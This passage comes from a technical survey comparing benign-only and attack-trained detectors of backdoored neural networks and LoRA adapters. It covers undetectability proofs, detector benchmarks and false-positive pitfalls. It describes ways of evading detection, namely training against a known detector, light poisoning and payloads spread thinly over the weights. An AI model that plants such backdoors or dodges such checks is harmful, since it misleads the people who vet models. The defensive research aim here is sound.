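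Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar white-box result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. This is the problem of finding a direction that involves only a few of the variables and in which noisy data vary slightly more than usual.

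The white-box results apply to any detector whose score and threshold can be computed efficiently. For large enough networks of these kinds, such a detector with a 5% false positive rate would find about 5% of the backdoors, and its score would have an AUC of about 50%.

These networks are close to an ideal case for benign-only detection. The defender knows exactly how honest training draws the random weights, so they can generate as many networks for calibration as they like and be certain that all of them are benign. Examples of attacks would not help. The attacker's method is efficient, so a defender who knows it can generate thousands of backdoored networks, each with its own key, and train a detector on them. But that detector is still an efficient algorithm, so the proof covers it too. The result therefore refutes the claim that all tampering shows up in the score, but it gives no reason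 to prefer attack-trained detectors.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude more broadly that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". For detectors that read the weights, they prove this only for the two kinds of one-hidden-layer network. Most networks in use have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the white-box result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such backdoors would survive further training.

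### Extensions and recent cryptographic findings

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend these results to networks with many layers and prove a stronger kind of undetectability, which holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. Unlike the usual backdoor, theirs lets its owner change any input a great deal while barely changing the network's output, which could make the network overlook something it ought to notice.

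The networks have to meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a smaller number m, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Bogdanov and colleagues then bound the total variation distance between backdoored and honest networks. This distance is the largest gap between detection rate and false positive rate that any detector could achieve. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is at most of the order of

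√(m / n).

This part of the proof requires no cryptographic assumption. The proof uses one only to show that nobody without the secret can efficiently find inputs that work just as well.

The bound is informative only if the first layer compresses its input heavily. In Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration, on small pictures of clothing, the first layer turns 784 numbers into 256, and √(256/784) is 0.57. A bound that large would still allow a good detector. Lowering it to 0.01 would require 10,000 times as many inputs as outputs. The researchers leave precise estimates for particular networks to future work.

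| Result | What the detector can see | Networks covered | Assumption | Detectors ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Answers only | Any | One-way functions exist | Efficient ones |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | All weights | One hidden layer, random features | Lattice problems are hard | Efficient ones |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | All weights | One hidden layer, random features | Sparse principal component analysis is hard | Efficient ones |
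| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Many layers, three conditions | None | All, up to the bound |

The idea is harder to extend to ordinary pretrained networks. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that the weights of such networks follow no known formula, so there is no exact benign distribution to compare them with. Their paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) both extend the idea to pretrained image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the two papers rely on different assumptions and on computational or experimental notions of undetectability. They also describe a 2024 extension to language models as far from practical.

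Many attackers in the research literature plant a backdoor only by adding training examples with false labels. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that such an attacker cannot keep the trigger rule cryptographically secret. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples of triggering and ordinary inputs as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule, because the defender can use any procedure by which the network could learn it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

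This doesn't support the premise about scores. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and proves nothing about detection. The method also requires examples of triggering inputs, which someone checking an unfamiliar network is unlikely to have.

Nothing published so far undermines the assumptions behind these proofs, despite several cryptographic discoveries in the second half of 2026. In July, the AI company Anthropic reported a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures in their black-box proof, but any one-way function is enough to build a signature scheme, so the failure of one scheme does not affect the theorem.

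In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. It exploits the special algebraic structure of the lattices behind several US encryption standards, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical, for lattices without that structure. The white-box proof relies on problems over arbitrary lattices, so the new algorithm does not undermine its assumption. Ryan (2026) concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that even for the structured lattices, the findings do not break the cryptography.

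On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, but said the weaknesses do not affect the new US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. Outsiders cannot check how this affects any particular system. The black-box theorem would hold as long as a single one-way function remained unbroken, and Bogdanov and colleagues' undetectability result does not depend on cryptography.

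### When modest power in every direction pays

The best reply in defense of benign-only detection is that a defender doesn't know what the next attack will look like. Suppose an attack in the 100-feature example is equally likely to move any feature. The test aimed at one feature then detects 5.9% of attacks on average, and the sum of squares detects 16%. The aimed test detects more only if the attack has more than about a one in eight chance of moving the feature it tests.

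The case for breadth is even stronger if the attacker knows which detector the defender uses. They will avoid changing the feature that the aimed test monitors, and that test will then do no better than flagging networks at random. The sum of squares works equally well whichever feature they change.

A broad test also loses little detection power when the changes are large. With 100 features, the sum of squares detects over 99% of attacks if a feature moves by 10 instead of 3. To reach the 91% that the aimed test achieves for a shift of 3, it needs a shift of about 7 with 100 features and about 21 with 10,000. *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* (Janssen, 2003) derives how the required shift grows for tests that maximise the worst-case detection rate over d dimensions. The shift is proportional to d^(1/4), so a hundred times as many dimensions require a shift only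 about three times as large. The paper also shows that no adaptive test, which uses the data to decide where to look, is best overall.

This reply works only for attacks that change at least one of the features. If an attack changes none of them, the sum of squares detects it 5% of the time, like any other test. The reply also assumes that attack-trained detectors do badly on unfamiliar attacks, which experiments would have to test. If the aimed test detected 20% of attacks on other features instead of 5%, it would beat the sum of squares whichever features the attack changed.

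A defender can also use both tests. If each has a false positive rate of 2.5%, the two together flag at most 5% of benign networks. They detect at least 85% of attacks on the monitored feature and about 12% of attacks on any other feature, compared with 91% and 5% for the aimed test alone. This is a good reason to add a benign-only detector to an attack-trained one, but a weaker reason to replace the attack-trained one.

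## Benign-only and attack-trained detectors compared

If the case for benign-only detection is right, a benign-only detector should do better than an attack-trained one on kinds of attack that the latter was not trained on. Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on the same networks in 2019, and the attack-trained one did clearly better. Their attacks are now dated, and newer studies mostly test only one kind of detector.

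Training detectors only on benign examples predates research on tampered networks. Detectors of messages hidden in digital images often do much worse when the hiding method changes, so some researchers trained theirs on clean images alone. Lyu and Farid, in *Steganalysis Using Color Wavelet Statistics and One-Class Support Vector Machines*, used a method that learns a boundary around the clean examples, and found that it made training much simpler. Rodriguez, Peterson and Agaian (2007), in *Steganography anomaly detection using simple one-class classification*, wanted a detector that would work regardless of the hiding method. They compared the same kind of boundary with a Parzen window, which estimates how densely the clean examples lie around each point. The Parzen window did better, probably because it generalises less. A detector that stays close to its clean examples catches more images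 that differ only slightly from them, but it should also flag more unfamiliar clean images. Both methods were trained only on clean images, so the comparison does not show whether either would beat a detector trained on attacks.

### Scoring a network by its answers

Meta Neural Trojan Detection, developed by Xu and colleagues, works without access to a network's weights. The defender sends the network ten fixed inputs, called queries, and joins the outputs into one list. If the network has ten classes, each output consists of ten confidence values, so the list has 100 numbers. A small two-layer network, the meta-classifier, turns this list into a score.

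Random queries work less well because a backdoored network gives the same outputs as a clean one on most inputs. Xu and colleagues start with random noise and tune the queries during training, together with the meta-classifier's weights. To do this, they backpropagate through the shadow models, which the defender trained and can inspect. Without this tuning, the AUC dropped by as much as 30%. Training all 4,096 shadow models took about 14 hours, but checking a new network took less than three milliseconds.

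The attack-trained version learns to separate 2,048 benign shadow models from 2,048 backdoored ones. Xu and colleagues call their recipe for the backdoored ones "jumbo learning". Each model gets its own random trigger, which changes an input x into

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × ((1 − α) × t + α × x).

Here m marks the part of the input that the trigger covers, t is the trigger's pattern and α is its transparency. In a fifth of the cases, the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole input. In the rest it is small, at most 5 × 5 pixels for images. The target class and the share of poisoned training examples (5% to 50%) are also random.

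The benign-only version uses only the benign shadow models. Its meta-classifier should give benign networks a high output M, so a low output is suspicious. Training minimises

½ × ‖θ‖ + (1/ν) × (1/n) × Σᵢ max(0, ρ − M(fᵢ)) − ρ,

where f₁, …, fₙ are the benign shadow models, θ stands for the meta-classifier's weights and ρ is a cutoff. The last term rewards a high cutoff, while the middle term penalises benign models that fall below it. The first term keeps the weights small, so that training cannot simply inflate every output. If a share s of the benign models lies below the cutoff, raising ρ by a small amount increases the middle term by s/ν times that amount and lowers the last term by the amount itself. The two effects cancel when s equals ν. The cutoff is therefore a quantile of the benign outputs, and the defender chooses the quantile by setting ν.

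### Results on familiar attacks

For each task, Xu and colleagues tested both versions on 256 benign networks and 256 backdoored networks per attack. The trigger replaces a small part of the input in a patch attack and faintly covers the whole input in a blending attack. The jumbo training set included both types of attack, though never with the same settings as in the test. The table gives the AUC.

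| Task | Attack | Benign-only | Attack-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Patch | 61.63% | 99.77% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Blending | 50% or less | 99.99% |
| Everyday pictures (CIFAR-10) | Patch | 63.99% | 91.95% |
| Everyday pictures (CIFAR-10) | Blending | 73.77% | 95.45% |
| Spoken commands | Patch | 87.45% | 99.90% |
| Spoken commands | Blending | 85.91% | 99.83% |
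| Electricity use | Patch | 94.36% | 98.10% |
| Electricity use | Blending | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Film reviews | Patch | 50% or less | 89.23% |

The benign-only detector performed nearly as well as the attack-trained one on the electricity data, where the networks distinguish homes from businesses by their consumption. On film reviews and blended digits, it did no better than guessing. A better threshold would not have helped, because AUC does not depend on one.

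Xu and colleagues don't explain these failures, but the tuned queries suggest a possible cause. In the attack-trained version, queries are tuned towards inputs on which benign and backdoored models disagree, and the digit queries developed small local patterns. The benign-only version has no backdoored models to compare with, so its queries can only be tuned to suit the benign ones, and they came to look like ordinary digits. A backdoored network is meant to treat ordinary digits normally, so the benign-only score probably depended on the inputs least likely to reveal a backdoor.

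If so, the weak assumption is that any tampering moves the score outside the benign range. Another benign-only score might do much better. But a designer without attacks to test on would have had trouble noticing the problem, because the queries fitted the benign models well.

### Attacks left out of training

All the backdoors in the jumbo training set had a single target class, and Xu and colleagues planted every one of them by poisoning the training data. They then tried three kinds of attack that break this pattern:

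- *All-to-all.* The trigger moves each class to the next one, so a network reads a 3 as a 4 and a 4 as a 5.
- *Parameter attack.* The attacker starts with a finished network, computes a trigger that suits it, and retrains it on examples reconstructed from the network itself.
- *Latent attack.* The backdoor stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the network for a task of their own. The detector examined the networks after fine-tuning.

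They ran the benign-only version on all three.

| Left-out attack | Task | Benign-only | Attack-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | Digits | 97.09% | 99.95% |
| All-to-all | CIFAR-10 | 70.38% | 98.62% |
| All-to-all | Electricity use | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| Parameter | Digits | 50% or less | 99.99% |
| Parameter | CIFAR-10 | 50% or less | 98.87% |
| Latent | Digits | 98.83% | 99.07% |
| Latent | CIFAR-10 | 50% or less | 92.78% |

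The attack-trained detector had the higher AUC in all seven tests. Its AUC also did not drop on attacks that were absent from its training. On CIFAR-10, it was 92% to 95% on the training attacks and 93% to 99% on the new ones. This is evidence against the premise that an attack-trained detector learns features specific to its training attacks, at least when those attacks are as varied as these were.

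In this experiment, the benign-only detectors' results depended more on the attack than the attack-trained detectors' results did. On digits, the benign-only AUC ranged from 50% or less for the blending and parameter attacks to 99% for the latent attack, while the attack-trained AUC never fell below 99%. This doesn't support the more modest claim that benign-only detectors depend less on the attack, even if they are worse overall.

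Xu and colleagues also tested new trigger shapes, including a heart, an apple and a watermark, which cover far more pixels than the patches in the training set. The attack-trained detector's AUC was 97% to almost 100% on digits and 89% to 98% on CIFAR-10. With triggers split into several separate parts, its AUC was at least 93% on all five tasks. They did not report results for the benign-only version on any of these shapes.

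It is debatable how new these attacks were. The all-to-all, parameter and latent backdoors differed from the training set in their goal or in how the attacker planted them, but their triggers were still small patches. The new shapes were still overlaid patterns. Later attacks such as WaNet, which warps the picture, do not fit the jumbo formula at all. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some future backdoors may not fit it, and suggest adding them to the training set when they appear. That would help only after an attacker had already used such a backdoor.

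The attack-trained detector was more sensitive to a change in the benign data than to new attacks. When Xu and colleagues trained the shadow models on similar pictures from another collection, its AUC for patch attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 83%, a larger drop than any of the new attacks caused.

Detection is harder when the attacker knows the detector. Xu and colleagues simulated an attacker who has a copy of the meta-classifier and its queries, and who adds the detector's score to the backdoored network's training loss. The detector always missed these networks, which lost hardly any accuracy. As a defence, they gave the meta-classifier secret random weights and tuned only the queries. This raised the AUC against such attackers to between 76% and 97%, depending on the task and attack. A benign-only detector would need a similar defence, since an attacker can train against a reconstruction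 loss in the same way.

### Payloads hidden in a different way

In *Model X-Ray*, Gilkarov and Dubin tested whether an attack-trained detector transfers between hidden payloads. They turn a network's weights into a greyscale image in which each byte is a pixel. The four bytes of each 32-bit weight go into separate parts of the image, so the lowest-order bits, which reconstruction loss nearly ignores, get as much space as the highest. An image network then learns to place images of benign networks near one another and far from images of attacked ones. A new network gets the label of the nearest group.

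The training set consisted of only six networks: three well-known image classifiers and an attacked copy of each. In contrast to their earlier study, Gilkarov and Dubin also tested each detector at severities other than the one in its training set. Their measure is

½ × (accuracy on benign networks + weighted accuracy on attacked networks),

where the weights favour the subtlest attacks. Flagging everything or nothing would score 50%. The best detectors, trained only on networks attacked at X = 4, averaged about 85% across all 23 severities on architectures that were not in the training set. There were only five benign networks in this test, and a score of 85% is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 30%. Still, the detectors had clearly learned more than the marks of one severity.

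A harder test used MaleficNet, an attack that spreads a payload thinly over many weights instead of overwriting their lowest bits. Gilkarov and Dubin report accuracies between 64% and 80% for six detectors on this attack, and conclude that training on one kind of payload can be enough to detect a very different kind.

The evidence for this is weak because the test had only 3 benign and 13 attacked networks. The published accuracies are probably averages of the rates for benign and attacked networks, since no whole number of correct verdicts out of 16 gives 80%, while passing all 3 benign networks and catching 8 of the 13 attacked ones gives an average of 80.8%. If so, the two best detectors caught 62% of the attacks with no false alarms, and flagging every network would score 50%, even though it would be right for 81% of them. But with only three benign networks, the true false positive rate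 could be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level.

Gilkarov and Dubin also used results on the new attack to select the six detectors. They trained this type of detector 50 times at each of the 23 severities, more than 1,000 in all. They kept those that were right on at least 60% of the benign and 60% of the attacked MaleficNet networks, and listed the ones that did best on the familiar attack. A detector that classified each network by coin toss would have about a one in seven chance of passing this filter and about a one in 28 chance of doing as well as the two at 80%, so about 36 of 1,000 such detectors would do that well. A real defender could not make this selection because the new attack would not be available yet.

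Gilkarov and Dubin also used a second image network, SRNet, which was designed to find messages hidden in pictures. It was better at detecting overwritten bits, but none of the detectors based on it succeeded on MaleficNet. This result supports the case against attack-trained detectors, since it would be expected if SRNet had learned marks specific to overwritten bits. The test did not include a benign-only detector, so it cannot show whether one would have done better.

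Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) also hid a payload in large language models, and report in *MEASER* that existing defences were weak against it.

### Detecting many kinds of backdoor without examples

The best evidence in favour of benign-only detection comes from TRODO, a detector that Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tested on eight kinds of backdoor. It begins with pictures that belong to none of the network's classes, such as badly distorted training images. A clean network should be unsure about these. TRODO changes each picture slightly, in the direction that most increases the network's confidence, and averages the gains:

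score = (1/n) × Σᵢ [c(xᵢ*) − c(xᵢ)].

Here c is the network's confidence in its most likely class, xᵢ is a picture, and xᵢ* is the changed version, at most a distance ε from the original. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that a backdoor creates "blind spots", regions where the network is confident about inputs unlike anything in its clean training data. A small change can push a strange picture into such a region, so the gain in confidence should be larger in a backdoored network than in a clean one.

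Both ε and the threshold come from a single clean classifier. Mirzaei and colleagues set ε to the smallest change that raises this classifier's average confidence to 50%. They then fit a normal distribution to its log-transformed confidence gains on individual pictures and choose the threshold so that the largest of 50 gains would stay below it with 95% probability. This puts the threshold at the 99.9th percentile, because 0.95^(1/50) is 0.999.

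TRODO therefore does not learn from attacks, but its threshold reflects how much the gain varies between pictures within one network, rather than across a population of benign networks. The false positive rate depends on how much the average gain varies between clean networks, which cannot be measured from a single network.

The test of TRODO used 160 clean networks and 20 with each kind of backdoor for each of five image datasets. TRODO's average accuracy was 90.7% for backdoors with a single target class and 87.5% for all-to-all backdoors. A version that uses no clean training pictures averaged about 79% on both. TRODO was less accurate on public test sets from the TrojAI programme, in which nearly half of the networks have backdoors. It scored between 77% and 86% in five rounds and 61% in the most recent one.

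These averages don't show the false positive rate or how well TRODO detects each attack. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks, an accuracy of 90.7% is compatible with any false positive rate from 0% to 19%. The main results also pool the eight attacks, so TRODO could miss every network with one kind of backdoor and lose only 6 percentage points of accuracy.

The score also has settings that cannot be determined from benign networks. Accuracy on MNIST was 91% at the 50% confidence level and 75% at 30%. Mirzaei and colleagues tried seven levels, and 50% was the best on four of the five datasets, so the attacks may have influenced the choice.

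Mirzaei and colleagues write that detectors trained on shadow models, such as Xu and colleagues', fail to generalise to new backdoors. In their benchmark, that detector had an accuracy of 58.1% on single-target backdoors and 23.8% on all-to-all ones. The second figure is hard to interpret, because a detector that passed every network would score 50%, and reversing all of this detector's verdicts would give 76%. Neural Cleanse scored 23.1% on the same networks. Unfamiliar attacks alone would normally push a detector's accuracy towards 50%, not far below it. The low scores may have another cause, so they are poor evidence that attack-trained detectors transfer badly.

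### Weak backdoors

A detector can cope with many kinds of backdoor and still miss the faint ones. Mirzaei and colleagues prove, for two simple types of network, that a backdoor makes the output more sensitive to small changes in the input. The effect grows at least in proportion to

(poisoned examples / clean examples) × size of the trigger.

This supports the idea behind TRODO, but it also suggests that an attacker could weaken the signal by using a small trigger and few poisoned examples, since the guaranteed effect is then close to zero.

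Other detectors have run into this problem. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) compares results for two methods that try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger and do not learn from examples of attacks:

| Detector | 5% of training data poisoned | 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 95% detected | 54% detected |
| BTI-DBF | 100% detected | 72% detected |

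These detectors can miss an attack they would otherwise catch if the attacker poisons less of the training data, which again contradicts the assumption that any tampering moves the score outside the benign range. Attack-trained detectors may have the same weakness. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, attackers poisoned at least 5% of the training data in both the familiar attacks and the jumbo training set, so the main results do not cover very light poisoning.

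Detection accuracy also depends on the attacker's goal. MM-BD, a detector meant for any type of trigger, looks for a class in which the network can reach unusually high confidence. In Mirzaei and colleagues' benchmark, its accuracy was 79.3% when the backdoor had a single target and 48.7% when the backdoor was all-to-all, so that no single class stood out. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), which describes the winning entries in a contest where detectors had to work without knowing the attack type, reports an accuracy of about 60% for MM-BD. The winning team improved on this considerably by changing how the method searches and how it decides which results are outliers. MM-BD uses no examples of attacks, but it assumes that a backdoor favours one class and fails when this is not true.

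### Adapters for language models

The newest studies cover LoRA adapters, small files that change how a large language model behaves. For each weight matrix it modifies, an adapter stores two much smaller matrices. Their product, ΔW, is the change that the user adds to the original weights. This helps the defender in one respect, because the adapter contains only the changes and the defender can check the original model against its published hash.

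Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarise an adapter in 20 numbers, five for each of four tables in one layer. Two of the five measure the size of the change and one measures how heavy-tailed its entries are. The other two describe whether the change acts mostly in a single direction. If σ₁, …, σᵣ are the singular values of ΔW in descending order, each one's share of the total is

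pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ),

and the two measures are p₁ and the entropy −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ. A change in a single direction has a p₁ of 1 and an entropy of 0. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoors to be concentrated in this way, because a backdoor often links one trigger to one simple response.

Each of three model families had its own detector, trained on 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters. Each detector classified 50 new benign and 50 new backdoored adapters without error, so these backdoors clearly left a strong trace in the weights. However, the test used the same two types of trigger as the training set, a rare word and a short phrase, at the same poisoning rates of 1% to 5%, so it provides no evidence about transfer to new triggers. Even in this familiar setting, a detector that classifies all 50 benign adapters correctly could still have a false positive rate of up to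 5.8%, at the 95% confidence level.

A benign-only detector could use the same 20 numbers, but without labelled examples its designer would not know whether to flag high or low values. According to Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, a backdoor can raise a statistic in one model family and lower it in another. Flagging both high and low values would use up part of the permitted false positives on the wrong side.

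*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) comes closer to a benign-only threshold. The adapters in this study turn a language model into a filter for malicious prompts, and the backdoor makes the filter pass any prompt that begins with a certain phrase. Lelle measured how much the size of an adapter's change to the model varies across 196 weight matrices. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, this statistic was higher in all 30 backdoored adapters than in any of the four clean ones, so a threshold at the highest clean value caught every attack.

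With only four clean adapters, that threshold would flag a new clean one a fifth of the time on average. The choice of statistic also depended on the attacks, because Lelle compared 19 candidates on the same clean and backdoored adapters, and this one separated them best. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used two kinds of concentration measure. Entropy also did fairly well in their study, with AUCs of 81% and 92%, but measures of how far the largest singular value dominates, which are close to p₁, had AUCs of only 52% to 64%. The two studies used different base models and tasks, so both findings may be correct, but someone who chose p₁ because of Lelle's results could easily miss the backdoors in the other study.

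The chosen statistic did not carry over to other models. On a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, its AUC fell from 100% to 65%, because random differences between training runs affected the weights more than the backdoor did. On a small model from another family, it fell to 56%. Several other statistics perfectly separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones there, but Lelle tested only six adapters. With so few, a statistic unrelated to backdoors has at least a 10% chance of separating the two groups in one direction or the other. Even changing the adapters' rank, which sets the size of the small tables, made the old threshold useless. It caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. All these tests used the same trigger, so the failures show that the standard for a benign adapter did not transfer.

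Lelle had more success with a detector that runs the model. It adds phrases to the start of malicious prompts and checks whether any of them make the filter pass the prompt. A threshold set using the clean adapters on the 1.5-billion-weight model also worked on the larger model and on the other family. But the results depend on the choice of phrases. The detector separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly when some phrases resembled the trigger, but when none did, it caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters, with no false alarms among the four clean ones. Lelle then planted a different trigger made of common English words. When no test phrase resembled this trigger, one of the detector's two measures, which looks for a phrase that works much better than the rest, failed completely.

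## Which models count as benign

The comparisons so far mostly varied the attack and kept the benign networks much the same, but in practice the benign networks change too. The case for benign-only detection depends on later benign networks resembling the ones used to set the threshold.

A detector's detection rate falls if it fails to transfer to new attacks, and its false positive rate rises if it fails to transfer to new clean networks. The second failure usually comes from benign shift, a difference between the clean networks used to fit the detector and those it is later applied to. The conformal guarantee does not hold under benign shift, because it covers only networks from the same source as the calibration set.

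### Why benign-only detectors are exposed

In the earlier example with 100 features, suppose a benign fine-tune raises one feature by 7. The sum-of-squares test, set for 5% false positives, flags this network about 90% of the time, as often as it flags an attack that raises a feature by 7. The single-feature test flags it only 5% of the time, unless the fine-tune changes the feature being tested. A broad test is sensitive to unknown attacks because it is sensitive to unknown changes in general, and most changes to public networks are benign.

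A defender can add such fine-tunes to the benign set, but bringing their false positive rate down to 5% means raising the sum-of-squares cutoff from 124.3 to about 183. The test then also catches only 5% of attacks with a shift of 7. If honest fine-tunes and attacks tend to move different features, an attack-trained detector can learn from labelled examples which features to ignore. Even so, a change in the benign data hurt the performance of Xu and colleagues' attack-trained detector more than any new attack did.

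Gilkarov and Dubin needed a separate detector for each architecture, which was an early sign of benign shift. A defender can read a network's architecture from its file and pick the matching detector. But the weights also depend on the task, the training data, the length of training and any later edits, and the published description of these may be incomplete or wrong.

### An honest fine-tune for an unusual task

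In the four-weight network used earlier to explain reconstruction loss, an attacker raised w₄ from 0.3 to 0.9, which raised the loss from 0.01 to 0.1255. Suppose someone honestly fine-tunes the original network for a task that requires neuron B to respond strongly to the input, and w₂ rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The compressed value z becomes 0.24, the rebuilt weights are (0.72, 0.24, 0.72, 0.24), and the loss is 0.122. A cutoff that flags the attack will almost certainly flag the fine-tune as well.

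Even a small share of unusual but benign fine-tunes can produce far more false alarms than there are real detections. Suppose 40 of 100,000 public networks are tampered with, the rate assumed earlier for illustration. If 1% of the networks are unusual fine-tunes and the detector flags half of those, it raises 500 false alarms. Even if it caught all 40 attacks and never flagged an ordinary network, only 7% of its flags would be correct. A false positive rate measured only on ordinary networks would leave out these false alarms.

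### A compressed copy

Quantization shrinks a network by rounding its weights to a small set of values. A simple method divides the largest absolute value in a weight matrix by 127 (for 8 bits) or 7 (for 4 bits) to get a step s, then rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of s. The typical rounding error is s/√12. The table compares this error with the change that a random payload makes, both as shares of the weights' typical size, assuming that the largest weight is four standard deviations from zero.

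| Change to the network | Typical change in a weight |
|---|---|
| Payload, X = 18 | 0.8% |
| Honest 8-bit copy | 0.9% |
| Payload, X = 20 | 3% |
| Payload, X = 22 | 13% |
| Honest 4-bit copy | 16% |
| Payload, X = 23 | 27% |

An untampered 4-bit copy made this way changes the weights more than a payload at X = 22 does. At that severity, the mean-plus-epsilon rule flagged 94% of attacked digit classifiers, so it would probably also flag most 4-bit copies of clean ones. Practical 4-bit formats usually give each small block of weights its own quantization step, which reduces the error to roughly 10% with blocks of 32. An 8-bit copy should cause few false alarms because its changes are too small for reconstruction loss to detect.

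Scores computed directly from the bits can wrongly flag a benign network whose number format has been converted. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only seven of a 32-bit weight's 23 fraction bits. Converting a 32-bit network to bfloat16 and back therefore sets the 16 lowest bits of every weight to zero, exactly as if an attacker had written a blank payload at X = 16. The weights barely change, so reconstruction loss stays the same, but a score sensitive enough to detect real payloads at X = 16 would almost certainly flag the converted network. A detector trained on attacks could also flag it unless its benign examples included converted networks.

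These conversions also destroy most payloads, because they discard the low-order bits that would hold the data. A converted copy can therefore look highly abnormal even though it is among the networks least likely to carry hidden malware. The simplest remedy is to keep a separate benign set for each number format, which multiplies the number of detectors again.

### Tampered networks in the benign set

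Contamination is a different failure, in which the benign set contains tampered networks that nobody has noticed. If 1 in 2,500 public networks is tampered with, a set of 20 has a 0.8% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 1,000 has a 33% chance. These figures assume the networks are independent, but many descend from the same few originals, and a backdoor in a popular original could survive in many of its descendants.

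The 19 ordinary losses from the earlier list have a mean of exactly 1 and a standard deviation of 0.095. Suppose the twentieth network in the set is an undetected attack with loss t. The mean moves to

1 + (t − 1)/20,

and the standard deviation becomes

√(0.0086 + (t − 1)²/20).

A cutoff at the mean plus a fixed ε therefore rises by only 5% of the attack's excess over the mean. A three-sigma cutoff rises by much more, approaching 72% of the excess for very high scores. The next table shows the effect on these rules, on two conformal cutoffs, and on a cutoff that replaces the mean and standard deviation with medians:

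median + 3 × 1.48 × (median distance from the median).

The factor 1.48 makes the last term match three standard deviations when scores are Gaussian.

| Cutoff | 19 benign losses only | One attack at 1.4 | One attack at 2 | One attack at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 1.29 | 1.41 | 1.78 | 3.90 |
| Conformal, α = 5% | 1.18 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
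| Conformal, α = 10% | 1.14 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Median rule | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

The conformal cutoff at α = 5% rises to the attack's score, as it did with the outlier in the earlier list, so an exact copy of the attack will pass however extreme that score is. A copy passes the three-sigma rule only if its loss is below about 1.41. The conformal rule at α = 10% still works with one attack in the calibration set, but would fail with two.

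The same holds for larger sets. If a share c of the calibration scores are attacks with very high scores, and the cutoff leaves a share α of all scores above it, then the share of benign scores above it is

(α − c) / (1 − c).

If the target false positive rate α is 1% and the fraction c of tampered models in the benign set is 0.5%, the real false positive rate is about 0.5%. The detector then flags fewer models than the defender intended and misses more attacks. Once c reaches α, the cutoff lies among the attack scores. A defender who wants a very low false positive rate therefore also needs a benign set with very few tampered models.

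The median rule works best in this example, and would keep working until nearly half of the set was contaminated. But it does not use the upper tail of the scores, so if clean networks sometimes score very high, the rule will keep flagging them.

No cutoff helps if tampered networks were also used to train the detector that produces the score. An autoencoder trained on several networks with the same backdoor can learn to reconstruct the traces that the backdoor leaves in them. Those networks, and later ones with the same backdoor, will then have ordinary reconstruction losses.

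### Comparing a network with a trusted earlier version

Many of these difficulties are smaller if the defender has a trusted earlier version of the network. The defender can then measure the change between the two versions and judge whether a benign update would produce a similar change. Both versions have the same architecture, and comparing them cancels out the peculiarities of the original task and training.

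A short calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose a score has standard deviation σ across benign networks, and correlation ρ between a benign network and its honest update. The difference between the two scores then has standard deviation

σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ)).

If the anomaly scores of a network and a related benign network each have standard deviation σ and their correlation ρ is 0.95, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.32σ. An attack that raises the network's score by σ would be hard to notice among unrelated networks, but it shifts this difference by more than three standard deviations. If ρ is below 0.5, the difference varies more than the score itself, so the comparison makes the attack harder to detect.

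This comparison allows for expected changes, which a hash check does not. The new benign set consists of honest updates, so benign shift can return in another form if later updates differ from those used to fit the detector. The comparison also misses any backdoor that was already in the earlier version, as a hash check would.

### How much an honest update changes a network

MIST, the detector that Pasini and colleagues built, learns from benign updates that the defender makes. The defender splits the original clean training data in half, trains a network on one half, and fine-tunes it on the other. Repeating this with different splits gives 15 pairs of clean networks, each consisting of a network before and after fine-tuning.

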